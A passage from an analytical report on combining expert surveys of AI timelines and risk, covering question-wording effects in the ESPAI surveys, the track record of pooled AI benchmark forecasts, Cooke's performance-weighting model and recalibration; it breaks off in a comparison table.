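The HLMI date fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That is less than the 17-year gap between the forms, but wording doesn't explain the drop. Grace and colleagues point out that even the form that gave the later date, at 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. They also compared the two rounds using only people who gave years. After trimming extreme answers, the average 50% date for HLMI was 12.5 years closer in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. A version's effect cancels out of such comparisons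 as long as it stays constant. AI Impacts even kept a mistake from an earlier survey so that the rounds would match, which is why the HLMI form stops at 40 years instead of the usual 50.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a different pattern. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would exist that can experience the world, for example by seeing or feeling pain. They too asked some people to give probabilities for fixed dates and others to give dates for fixed probabilities. The table compares these two question forms in both surveys. The probabilities in its last column come from straight lines drawn between the median years that people gave for 10%, 50% and 90%.

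| Question and group | Date | Median answer, set dates | Implied by set probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI researchers | 10 years ahead | 10% | 23% |
| | 20 years ahead | 30% | 50% |
| | 40 years ahead | 50% | 77% |
| Subjective experience, AI researchers | 2034 | 25% | 18% |
| | 2100 | 70% | 90% |
| Subjective experience, US public | 2034 | 30% | 18% |
| | 2100 | 60% | Over 90% |

Asking about set dates gave lower probabilities for HLMI throughout. For subjective experience, it gave higher probabilities for 2034 and lower ones for 2100. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the 50% years didn't differ significantly between the forms (p = 0.882). This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because their set-date form had no date between 2034 and 2100, so many of its 50% years depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

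### Why the two forms disagree

People who are unsure may give probabilities that are too close to 50%. If everyone moved a quarter of the way from their real view towards 50%, 18% would become 26% and 90% would become 80%. This is roughly what happened with the researchers' forecasts for subjective experience. But it can't fully explain their answers, because the median researcher gave only a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience already existed in 2024, and the same shift would have produced at least 12.5%. Perhaps people shift less towards 50% when they feel they know the answer.

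A pull towards 50% also doesn't explain the HLMI answers. It would have raised the figure for 10 years ahead from 23% to about 30%, but people who were given set dates said 10%.

A missing answer option may explain part of the gap for distant dates. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for years, they didn't let people answer "never", and they warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. Their other results suggest that it mattered. When they asked for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, the median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't be 90% confident that AI will have subjective experience by any year, but the public had to name such a year, and their median answer was 2075.

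Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a box to tick for "never". ESPAI's respondents could type the word, which the organisers recorded as 100 million years in 2023, but the form didn't prompt them to. People who would have ticked a box may have written 100 or 200 years instead.

Another possible cause is that people adjust too little from their first answer. Someone who first gives "5 years" for a 10% chance may stay too close to that for 50% and 90%. Someone who first gives a low probability for 10 years ahead may raise it too little for later years. This would make answers to the HLMI forms differ in the direction observed. It wouldn't explain why the forms already differ on the first answer, and none of these surveys tested the idea. Organisers could test it by reversing the order of the three questions for half of the respondents.

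### Tasks against occupations

The gap between HLMI, which concerns every task, and FAOL, which concerns every occupation, is much larger. The table gives the dates from all four rounds. The 2024 dates are as reported by Portfolio.hu (2026).

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
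| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | Not reported | 2042 | Not reported | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Since 2022, the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL have both moved closer. The gap between them has narrowed in years but grown slightly relative to the time remaining, so the narrowing doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are becoming more consistent. In 2024, respondents put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI.

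For anyone who accepts that machines able to do every task could also do every occupation,

$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t)\ \ge\ F_{\text{HLMI}}(t)$$

in every year $t$. Averaging probabilities preserves the inequality, and random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the pooled curves should obey it too, apart from noise. They don't. In 2023, the HLMI curve stood at 50% for 2047. The FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 20% only in 2051, so it was at about 17% in 2047, when it should have been at least 50%.

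Some of this gap could come from different instructions. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so those asked about FAOL could allow for wars or a collapse in research. But even if a disruption would rule out automation completely, respondents would have to put the chance of one before 2047 at about two in three to lower 50% to 17%. That is far too high for the instructions to be the main cause.

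The order of questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices in 2023 were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science. Respondents therefore reached the FAOL question with a hard case in mind, while those asked about HLMI may have pictured more typical tasks. If so, the FAOL answers may be the more careful ones, since "every task" in the HLMI question also includes the tasks of the last occupation. But thinking about one distant date may also have led respondents to give too late a date for FAOL.

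Some respondents may also have misread the definition of FAOL as including adoption, which could add decades to their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents to both questions read "Think feasibility, not adoption." If specialists in forecasting can read FAOL this way, some of the 774 respondents who answered the FAOL question probably did too.

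In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they had worked in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI forecast, because half of the areas would still be below human level at that point, and HLMI requires machines to do everything. The method also assumes a constant pace, though most respondents said that progress had sped up.

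### Wordings of the catastrophe question

In 2023, every respondent answered a question about the long-run impact of HLMI, and nearly all also answered one of three questions about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians and means are from AI Impacts, and the last column is from Grace and colleagues.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
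|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, "e.g. human extinction", if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Loss of control over AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents' median and mean estimates were nevertheless higher for extinction from loss of control. If answers have a standard deviation of 22 points, the 3.2-point difference between the means is about three times what noise would typically produce. A likely reason is that the wording describes a specific mechanism, which makes the outcome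 easier to imagine. The version with a time limit has a slightly lower mean than the version without one, as it should.

The 9% in the last row is harder to explain, because the same people answered that question and the others. "Extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction, and respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. Their answers should therefore have been at least as high as for extinction, unless they thought much of the danger came from less capable AI. The format may be responsible, because respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. An undecided person might write 20% for each outcome here, but 50% when asked about extinction alone. If a quarter of respondents did this and the others averaged 5.5% both times, the means would be 9.1% and 16.6%. The actual means are 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.6% across the three extinction versions.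 This is only an illustration, but the anonymised answers are public, so a forecaster could check how many people wrote exactly 50%.

These four versions also cover only a small part of the possible wordings. All of them asked for percentages, and none gave examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and the results differed between wordings by a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers to be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher answers. Still, nobody has tried example odds on ESPAI's respondents, so the range of means, from 9% to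 19%, is a minimum for the effect of wording.

### What to do with conflicting versions

The simplest option is to report each version separately, so readers can choose the one that matches their question. In practice, they tend to pick one and ignore the other. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date. This is a small sample, but both dates were available to the writers of all seven articles. Reporting the results separately also doesn't give the labour ministry a single probability.

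Adamczewski therefore prefers to merge the versions with equal weight. He pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and resamples the FAOL answers so that each counts about 2.2 times, because fewer people gave them. If the wording effects were independent, averaging two versions would cut the typical wording error by 29%. For 2047, merging the 2023 means gives about 34%, halfway between 50% and 17%.

The equal weights are hard to justify, though. If AI Impacts had added a third question that closely resembled HLMI and also produced 50%, equal weights would have raised the result to 39% without anyone learning anything new about AI. And if most FAOL respondents misread the definition, merging the two questions brings half of their error into the forecast. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

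He also considers a deeper objection, that researchers whose answers change this much with the wording may have no settled opinion to measure. He replies that those who object to merging tasks and occupations already accept a similar merger, since earlier analyses combined the two date forms without complaint. That is a fair point about consistency, but the case for merging the date forms is stronger because they ask about exactly the same event.

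A forecaster could instead change the answers as little as possible to make them logically consistent. For 2047, FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI, so the forecaster looks for the probabilities closest to the survey's 50% for HLMI and 17% for FAOL that meet this condition. Minimizing the sum of the squared changes with equal weights makes both 34%, the same as merging. Weighting each version by its number of respondents makes both 40%. For extinction, the same method with respondent weights raises the general version and lowers the loss-of-control version until both reach 17.3%, and leaves the 100-year version at 14.4%.

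This correction has a better rationale than plain merging because it changes only answers that conflict. It doesn't change a pair that obeys the rule, even if one answer is badly wrong. It also assumes that an occupation is nothing more than its tasks. A respondent who thinks that running a hospital takes more than doing each task in turn wouldn't accept the correction.

The remaining option is to choose one version and state why. For extinction, the 100-year version is a reasonable choice because a forecast needs a date and the other versions don't give one. Using it alone discards about three-quarters of the answers, but with a standard deviation of 22 points, the sampling error of the mean rises only from 0.4 to 0.9 points, much less than the differences between versions.

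There are reasonable arguments for using either the HLMI or the FAOL answers. HLMI respondents were given an explicit assumption about disruption and had fewer earlier questions to influence them, while FAOL respondents had considered specific jobs. A forecaster who already expects automation soon will find the arguments for HLMI more convincing. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down their choice and reasons before they see the results, but it is too late to do that for ESPAI.

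It makes sense for the ministry to merge the two date forms, because they concern one event and there is little reason to prefer either. Any merged figure it sees should come with the separate HLMI and FAOL results and an error range that reflects the gap between them. The standard error of the average of two versions is roughly half that gap. For 2047, this is about 16 percentage points either side of 34%, compared with about one point from sampling. An estimate based on two versions is crude, but it is much closer to the real uncertainty than the narrow bands around the published curves.

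Outcomes could eventually show which date form works better. Grace and colleagues used both forms for 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment-processing website, and expected most to be feasible within ten years. As the outcomes become known, a forecaster can score the answers to each form separately. Forecasters can't test the choice between HLMI and FAOL this way, because neither question will settle until machines can do nearly all human work.

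## How accurate pooled AI forecasts have been, and weights based on track records

Enough short-range questions have settled to compare some pooled AI forecasts with what happened. The most detailed comparison uses a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, in which 421 respondents predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. The pooled forecast is the median of the respondents' medians, as Eli Lifland explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than ESPAI's researchers did.

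The XPT adds older forecasts, from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025. LEAP and ESPAI contribute a few more settled questions. Most of the settled AI questions concern benchmarks, sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

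| Who forecast | Question | Pooled forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest | OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
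| AI Digest | Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI Digest | Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| AI Digest | OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | 60% | Yes | Right side of 50% |
| AI Digest | OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | 65% | Yes | Right side of 50% |
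| AI Digest | OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear rating to high | 30% | Yes | Too low |
| XPT superforecasters; experts | Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3%; 21.4% | Happened | Too low |
| XPT superforecasters; experts | Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2%; 25% | Happened | Too low |
| XPT superforecasters; experts | Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1%; 43.5% | Happened | Too low |
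| XPT superforecasters; experts | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened | Too low |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026: difficult programming | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI can fine-tune an open-source language model by itself | At least 50% by 2028 | Probably met by end of 2025 | None clear |

For single events, "too low" means the event happened after the pool gave it less than a 50% chance. One such result doesn't show the probability was wrong.

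The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The survey's starting figure came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, which often produce lower scores. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first reported 66.3% and later raised the score to 72.6%. Errors of a few points are therefore weak evidence of how good the forecasters are.

The errors on revenue and public concern are too large to explain this way. The form gave respondents a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion, so everyone who multiplied the printed figure by an expected growth rate made the same error. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew about 4.8-fold, so even from the correct starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

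On the three risk ratings, the pool's average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Respondents had also forecast a rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category, so the question has no outcome.

The XPT participants did worse on AI. Across the four AI questions in the table, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. But both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general.

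Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured those rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A forecaster should therefore compare a pooled forecast with the trend rule before treating its accuracy as evidence of skill.

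LEAP's experts answered the programming question in November and December 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one problem set soon after the survey closed. The organisers will use the best score on any set, so a lower score on a later set can't bring the outcome below 33%.

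A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. If those problems were a random sample from a larger set, its score on the larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The reader added that earlier models had together already solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The median forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the rise to 33% is weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability than it appears.

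ESPAI's milestones are harder to score because respondents judged when a task would become feasible, and people can disagree about whether that has happened. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it. In 2025, AI passed the human baseline on RE-Bench, which includes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. AI has therefore probably met ESPAI's fine-tuning milestone, although the benchmark reports an average over several tasks.

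Two other ESPAI milestones were winning the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and proving publishable theorems. *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents had also found proofs or counterexamples, verified by proof-checking software, for more than a dozen open questions. But the Olympiad is a different contest from the Putnam, and a strict judge might require the AI to write the paper as well as find the proof. Before scoring these milestones, a forecaster would need to set the rules and find a judge who doesn't know what the survey predicted.

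### Why a dozen questions are not a dozen tests

A single advance in AI can raise scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely related to those on the other three benchmarks in its analysis, perhaps because all five benchmarks depend on the same underlying ability.

The AI Digest survey was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who had already answered, and about 10% above it among those who answered later. The pooled forecast was almost exactly right because it mixed the two groups.

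An invented example shows why this makes calibration hard to judge. Suppose a pool gives each of twelve benchmark milestones a 25% chance, and there is a 20% chance of an unexpected jump in AI capability. If the jump comes, each milestone has an 85% chance, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each milestone's overall chance is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%, so the pool's forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

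| Milestones that happen, out of 12 | Chance if the questions are independent | Chance if they share one possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16% | 53% |
| 2 to 4 | 68% | 27% |
| 5 to 7 | 15% | 1% |
| 8 or more | 0.3% | 20% |

If eight milestones happen, a forecaster who assumes independence will conclude that the pool was far too cautious. With one shared jump, that result has a one-in-five chance even though the pool's probabilities are right. The pool is also likely to look too optimistic, since the most common result is one milestone or none. More benchmark questions from the same year wouldn't help much, because by the effective-number formula, twelve questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones.

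The same problem affects comparisons between groups. On the four AI questions in the XPT, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what happened. If the questions were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four outcomes came from the same surge in language models, the evidence would be closer to that from a single typical question, which favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

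Intervals give another check on calibration. Some AI Digest respondents added ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
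| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Altogether, 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which is consistent with good calibration. However, the ranges covered only seven outcomes, so a surprise in any one of them affected more than a hundred ranges at once. Treating each question as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 87% for the long-run share, and this interval is too narrow if the questions are correlated. The results don't show serious overconfidence overall, but seven outcomes are too few to establish good calibration.

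### How unsettled questions bias the record

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve "yes" as soon as it happens, sometimes years early, but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Until then, the resolved questions overrepresent events that happened quickly.

Suppose a calibrated pooled forecast gives each of 100 milestones a 30% chance of happening by 2030, with that chance spread evenly over the ten years before the deadline. After five years, about 15 have happened and none has failed, because no deadline has passed. Someone who scores only the resolved questions will find that events forecast at 30% happened 100% of the time.

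Including the open questions and scoring each forecast at today's date fixes this. The pool's cumulative curves gave each milestone a 15% chance of being reached by the halfway point, so 15 out of 100 is exactly what the pool predicted. Scoring at today's date is easy with ESPAI's fitted curves but harder with a survey that asked only about the deadline, because the forecaster must assume how the probability is spread over the years.

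One XPT question that could produce this bias asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by the end of 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does so in 2027, the experts will immediately score better on the question. If he never does, the superforecasters will score better, but by a smaller margin and only at the end of 2030. Similarly, before 2026 began, LEAP's organisers could tell that 14% was too low on its programming question, but they could not yet have shown that a forecast of 60% was too high.

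ESPAI's task list has a different bias. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any they thought AI could already do. Respondents were asked how many years remained until each task became feasible, so they couldn't give a date in the past, and almost any answer for these tasks was too late. Including them makes respondents look more prone to predicting progress too late than they would on tasks AI couldn't yet do when they answered.

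### Whether short-range accuracy identifies better long-range forecasters

A ministry might decide whose HLMI date to trust by looking at who has best forecast questions that are now settled. The AI Digest survey allows a direct test of whether more accurate forecasters expect HLMI earlier or later, because respondents gave HLMI dates as well as forecasts for five benchmarks. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

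This doesn't prove that the groups were equally skilled, but their scores give almost no reason to prefer either. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the date might still be a separate disagreement. As Epoch AI explains, two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about how much they matter. If one thinks a system with those scores can nearly replace a researcher and the other thinks real research is far messier than the test, no benchmark result can show which of them is right.

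Lifland writes that, since respondents were about right on benchmarks, the world is "naively" on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date. But people with later dates were just as accurate, which is a good reason to resist that inference.

In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the participants who gave high probabilities of catastrophe nor those who gave low ones can cite their scores as support. However, 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.16. With 169 participants, that is barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the settled questions also had little to do with AI, so they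 may have measured the wrong skill.

There is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts over shorter periods. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is a small fraction of the wait that ESPAI's researchers forecast for HLMI.

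Questions with deadlines a few years away could help bridge this gap. In a 2026 LEAP wave, panelists predicted when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The outcome will test the groups over a longer period than AI Digest's one-year questions, though it is only one question about one kind of ability.

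### Cooke's classical model

If some experts do have more skill, the forecaster needs a rule for turning their track records into weights. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes a widely tested rule called the classical model. In this model, each expert gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for quantities such as next year's benchmark score.

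**Calibration questions.** Experts answer the study's main questions and about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst decides how much weight to give each expert on the main questions by comparing their calibration answers with the true values.

**Statistical accuracy.** The five percentiles divide the possible values into six intervals. If an expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into them with probabilities

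$$p=(0.05,\ 0.20,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.20,\ 0.05).$$

Let $s_j$ be the share of $N$ true values that actually fell into interval $j$. The analyst calculates

$$r=2N\sum_{j=1}^{6}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j},$$

where an empty interval contributes zero. A larger $r$ means a worse match. The accuracy score $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom.

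Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions. Anna's counts in the six intervals are 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0, which gives $r$ = 2.2 and $C$ = 0.82. Half of the true values fall outside the range between Ben's 5th and 95th percentiles, so he is overconfident. His counts are 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3, which gives $r$ = 10.8 and $C$ = 0.056.

**Informativeness.** An expert could be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it a little at both ends. If $v_j$ is the share of this range that an expert's interval $j$ takes up, the information score is

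$$I=\sum_{j=1}^{6}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{v_j},$$

averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range, and higher for someone who concentrates it. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the range on a logarithmic scale.

**Weights.** Each expert's unscaled weight is $C\times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off the analyst chooses. If Anna's information score is 1 and Ben's is 2, their unscaled weights are 0.82 and 0.11. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives Anna 88% and Ben 12%. With a cut-off of 0.1, Anna would get all the weight. The analyst then takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

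Ben's narrow ranges couldn't make up for his poor accuracy. By design, accuracy counts for more, because information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three within a panel, while accuracy scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. The method therefore depends heavily on the true answers to a few questions, and Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences in accuracy.

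### Tests of the model and the dispute over them

Cooke compares the model's performance-weighted pool with an equally weighted pool in 58 studies of subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets and disease. The performance-weighted pool had the better combined score in 53 studies and the better statistical accuracy in 45. But this comparison used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours the model.

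A fairer test uses some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. In the most recent results that Cooke cites, pools with these weights scored better than pools with equal weights, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00000018).

The dispute is partly about how to divide so few questions. If an analyst uses eight of ten to set the weights, only two remain for the test. If the analyst uses five, the weights rest on half the usual evidence, which handicaps the model. Cooke names the choice of division as one difficulty with these tests, along with combining results from very different studies. The analyst also can't choose the best cut-off, as is usual. Even these tests cover only the calibration questions, because the true values of the quantities being studied seldom become known in time.

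Cooke therefore also tested whether experts differ in skill at all. A computer randomly reassigned the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting differences between them. If the differences had only been noise, a real panel's average accuracy would have ranked, on average, at the 50th percentile of its scrambled versions. Over the 58 studies, it averaged about the 76th. This is strong evidence that the experts differed in skill, although Cooke estimates that they may not have in a fifth to a quarter of the studies. It doesn't show that ten questions are enough to identify the better experts in a particular panel.

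These results seem to conflict with the economists' experience that simple averages are hard to beat. One possible reason is that the classical model scores experts on whole ranges, and experts differ greatly in how overconfident they are, whereas economists' single-number forecasts tend to be similar.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) also compares single-number forecasts. In 49 studies, the median of the performance-weighted distribution missed the true value by an average of 2.2 times that value, compared with 3.8 times for equal weights. Averaging the experts' medians directly gave an average miss of 1,472 times the true value. A few enormous errors dominate such averages, and Cooke warns that they may never converge as forecasts are added, so the gap between 2.2 and 3.8 is an unreliable measure of the benefit of performance weights. The much larger gap between 3.8 and 1,472 suggests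 that choosing a sensible pooling rule matters more than choosing the weights.

### What the model would need for AI questions

ESPAI can't provide the track records needed for weighting. Each respondent estimated dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so even if every task were resolved, no respondent would have ten results. LEAP's panelists answer many more questions. They usually give three percentiles, which create four intervals with a 25% probability each. An analyst could score forecasts using these intervals, but couldn't tell whether a panelist's estimates of extreme values were sensible.

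The calibration questions also need to be nearly independent, because the formula for $C$ treats each true value as separate evidence. In the 40 panels that Cooke analysed, the average correlation between questions was only 0.06. AI benchmarks are probably much more correlated. Suppose one unexpected model release moves the true values for two questions from just below Anna's 95th percentiles to above them. Her accuracy score would fall from 0.82 to 0.17, and her weight by almost four-fifths, although only one event surprised her. A colleague who always predicts fast progress could gain most of the weight she loses.

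LEAP's organisers could reduce this problem by choosing calibration questions whose answers depend on different causes, such as questions about electricity use, hiring, company revenue and a single benchmark. These would also test some of the knowledge needed to forecast social outcomes. The forecaster would still have to assume that people who give realistic ranges for next year also give them for 2050. For HLMI, the forecaster could reasonably show a performance-weighted forecast beside the equally weighted one, without treating it as better.

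### Recalibrating the pooled forecast

Instead of reweighting the respondents, a forecaster can correct the pool itself. Recalibration fits a correction to past forecasts and applies it to new ones. For probabilities, a common form is

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the pooled forecast and $\hat p$ the corrected one. A positive $a$ raises every probability. A $b$ above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, like extremizing, and a $b$ below 1 moves them towards it. The forecaster chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest log loss on settled questions.

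Suppose that, on past benchmark questions, events that a pool gave a 20% chance happened 35% of the time, and events that it gave a 60% chance happened 75% of the time. The correction that fits both has $a$ = 0.71 and $b$ = 0.96. It raises a new forecast from 40% to 58%, which is sensible if the new question is also about benchmarks and the pool's forecasts are still as cautious as before. The same correction would raise ESPAI's median for human extinction or disempowerment from 5% to 11%, only because AI had done better than expected on benchmarks.

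The AI Digest results show the same problem in real data. On the five benchmarks, the actual improvement averaged 1.19 times the predicted improvement, so a forecaster could multiply every predicted increase by 1.19.

| Question | Starting value | Pooled forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion |
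| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The correction removes only a small part of the error on revenue and makes the forecast of public concern worse. Faster progress on benchmarks may lead more businesses to pay for AI, but sales also depend on prices and on how easily firms can use it. The share of Americans who call technology the country's top problem depends on what else worries them. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

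A correction fitted to earlier forecasts can also fail on later forecasts for the same benchmark. The FrontierMath forecasts made before o3 was announced were too low, so a correction fitted to them would have raised later forecasts. Those made after the announcement were already too high, and the correction would have made them worse. Applying one group's correction to another group is also risky, because XPT participants were much too cautious about benchmarks in 2022, while AI Digest's respondents were about right for 2025.

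Recalibration is therefore most useful when the same kind of people answer the same kind of question many times. LEAP may eventually provide enough such questions on AI adoption or revenue. A forecaster with only a few settled questions can apply part of the estimated correction, such as half of $a$, and check whether it improves forecasts that weren't used to fit it. Extinction has no past outcomes to fit, so any correction would have to come from a different kind of event.

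## Reconciling surveys that disagree

Even after a forecaster has pooled and corrected one survey, results from other surveys will differ, sometimes by decades. Part of the gap is usually because the surveys asked different questions. The rest may be real disagreement between groups, in which case the forecaster has to decide whether to combine their answers.

### Current forecasts side by side

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering of leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for their forecasts, and 59 let them publish the answers. The tables compare these with the ESPAI results from December 2024, which Portfolio.hu reports, and with several other panels. Metaculus's date comes from its own list of AGI questions in July 2026, and the XPT dates from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

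| Survey and date | Group | Event | Condition | Statistic | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, Dec 2024 | AI researchers | HLMI: machines can do every task | No major disruption to science | 50% point of pooled curve | 2042 |
| ESPAI, Dec 2024 | AI researchers | FAOL: machines can do every occupation | None | 50% point of pooled curve | 2098 |
| LEAP, Apr–May 2026 | Experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median | 2050 |
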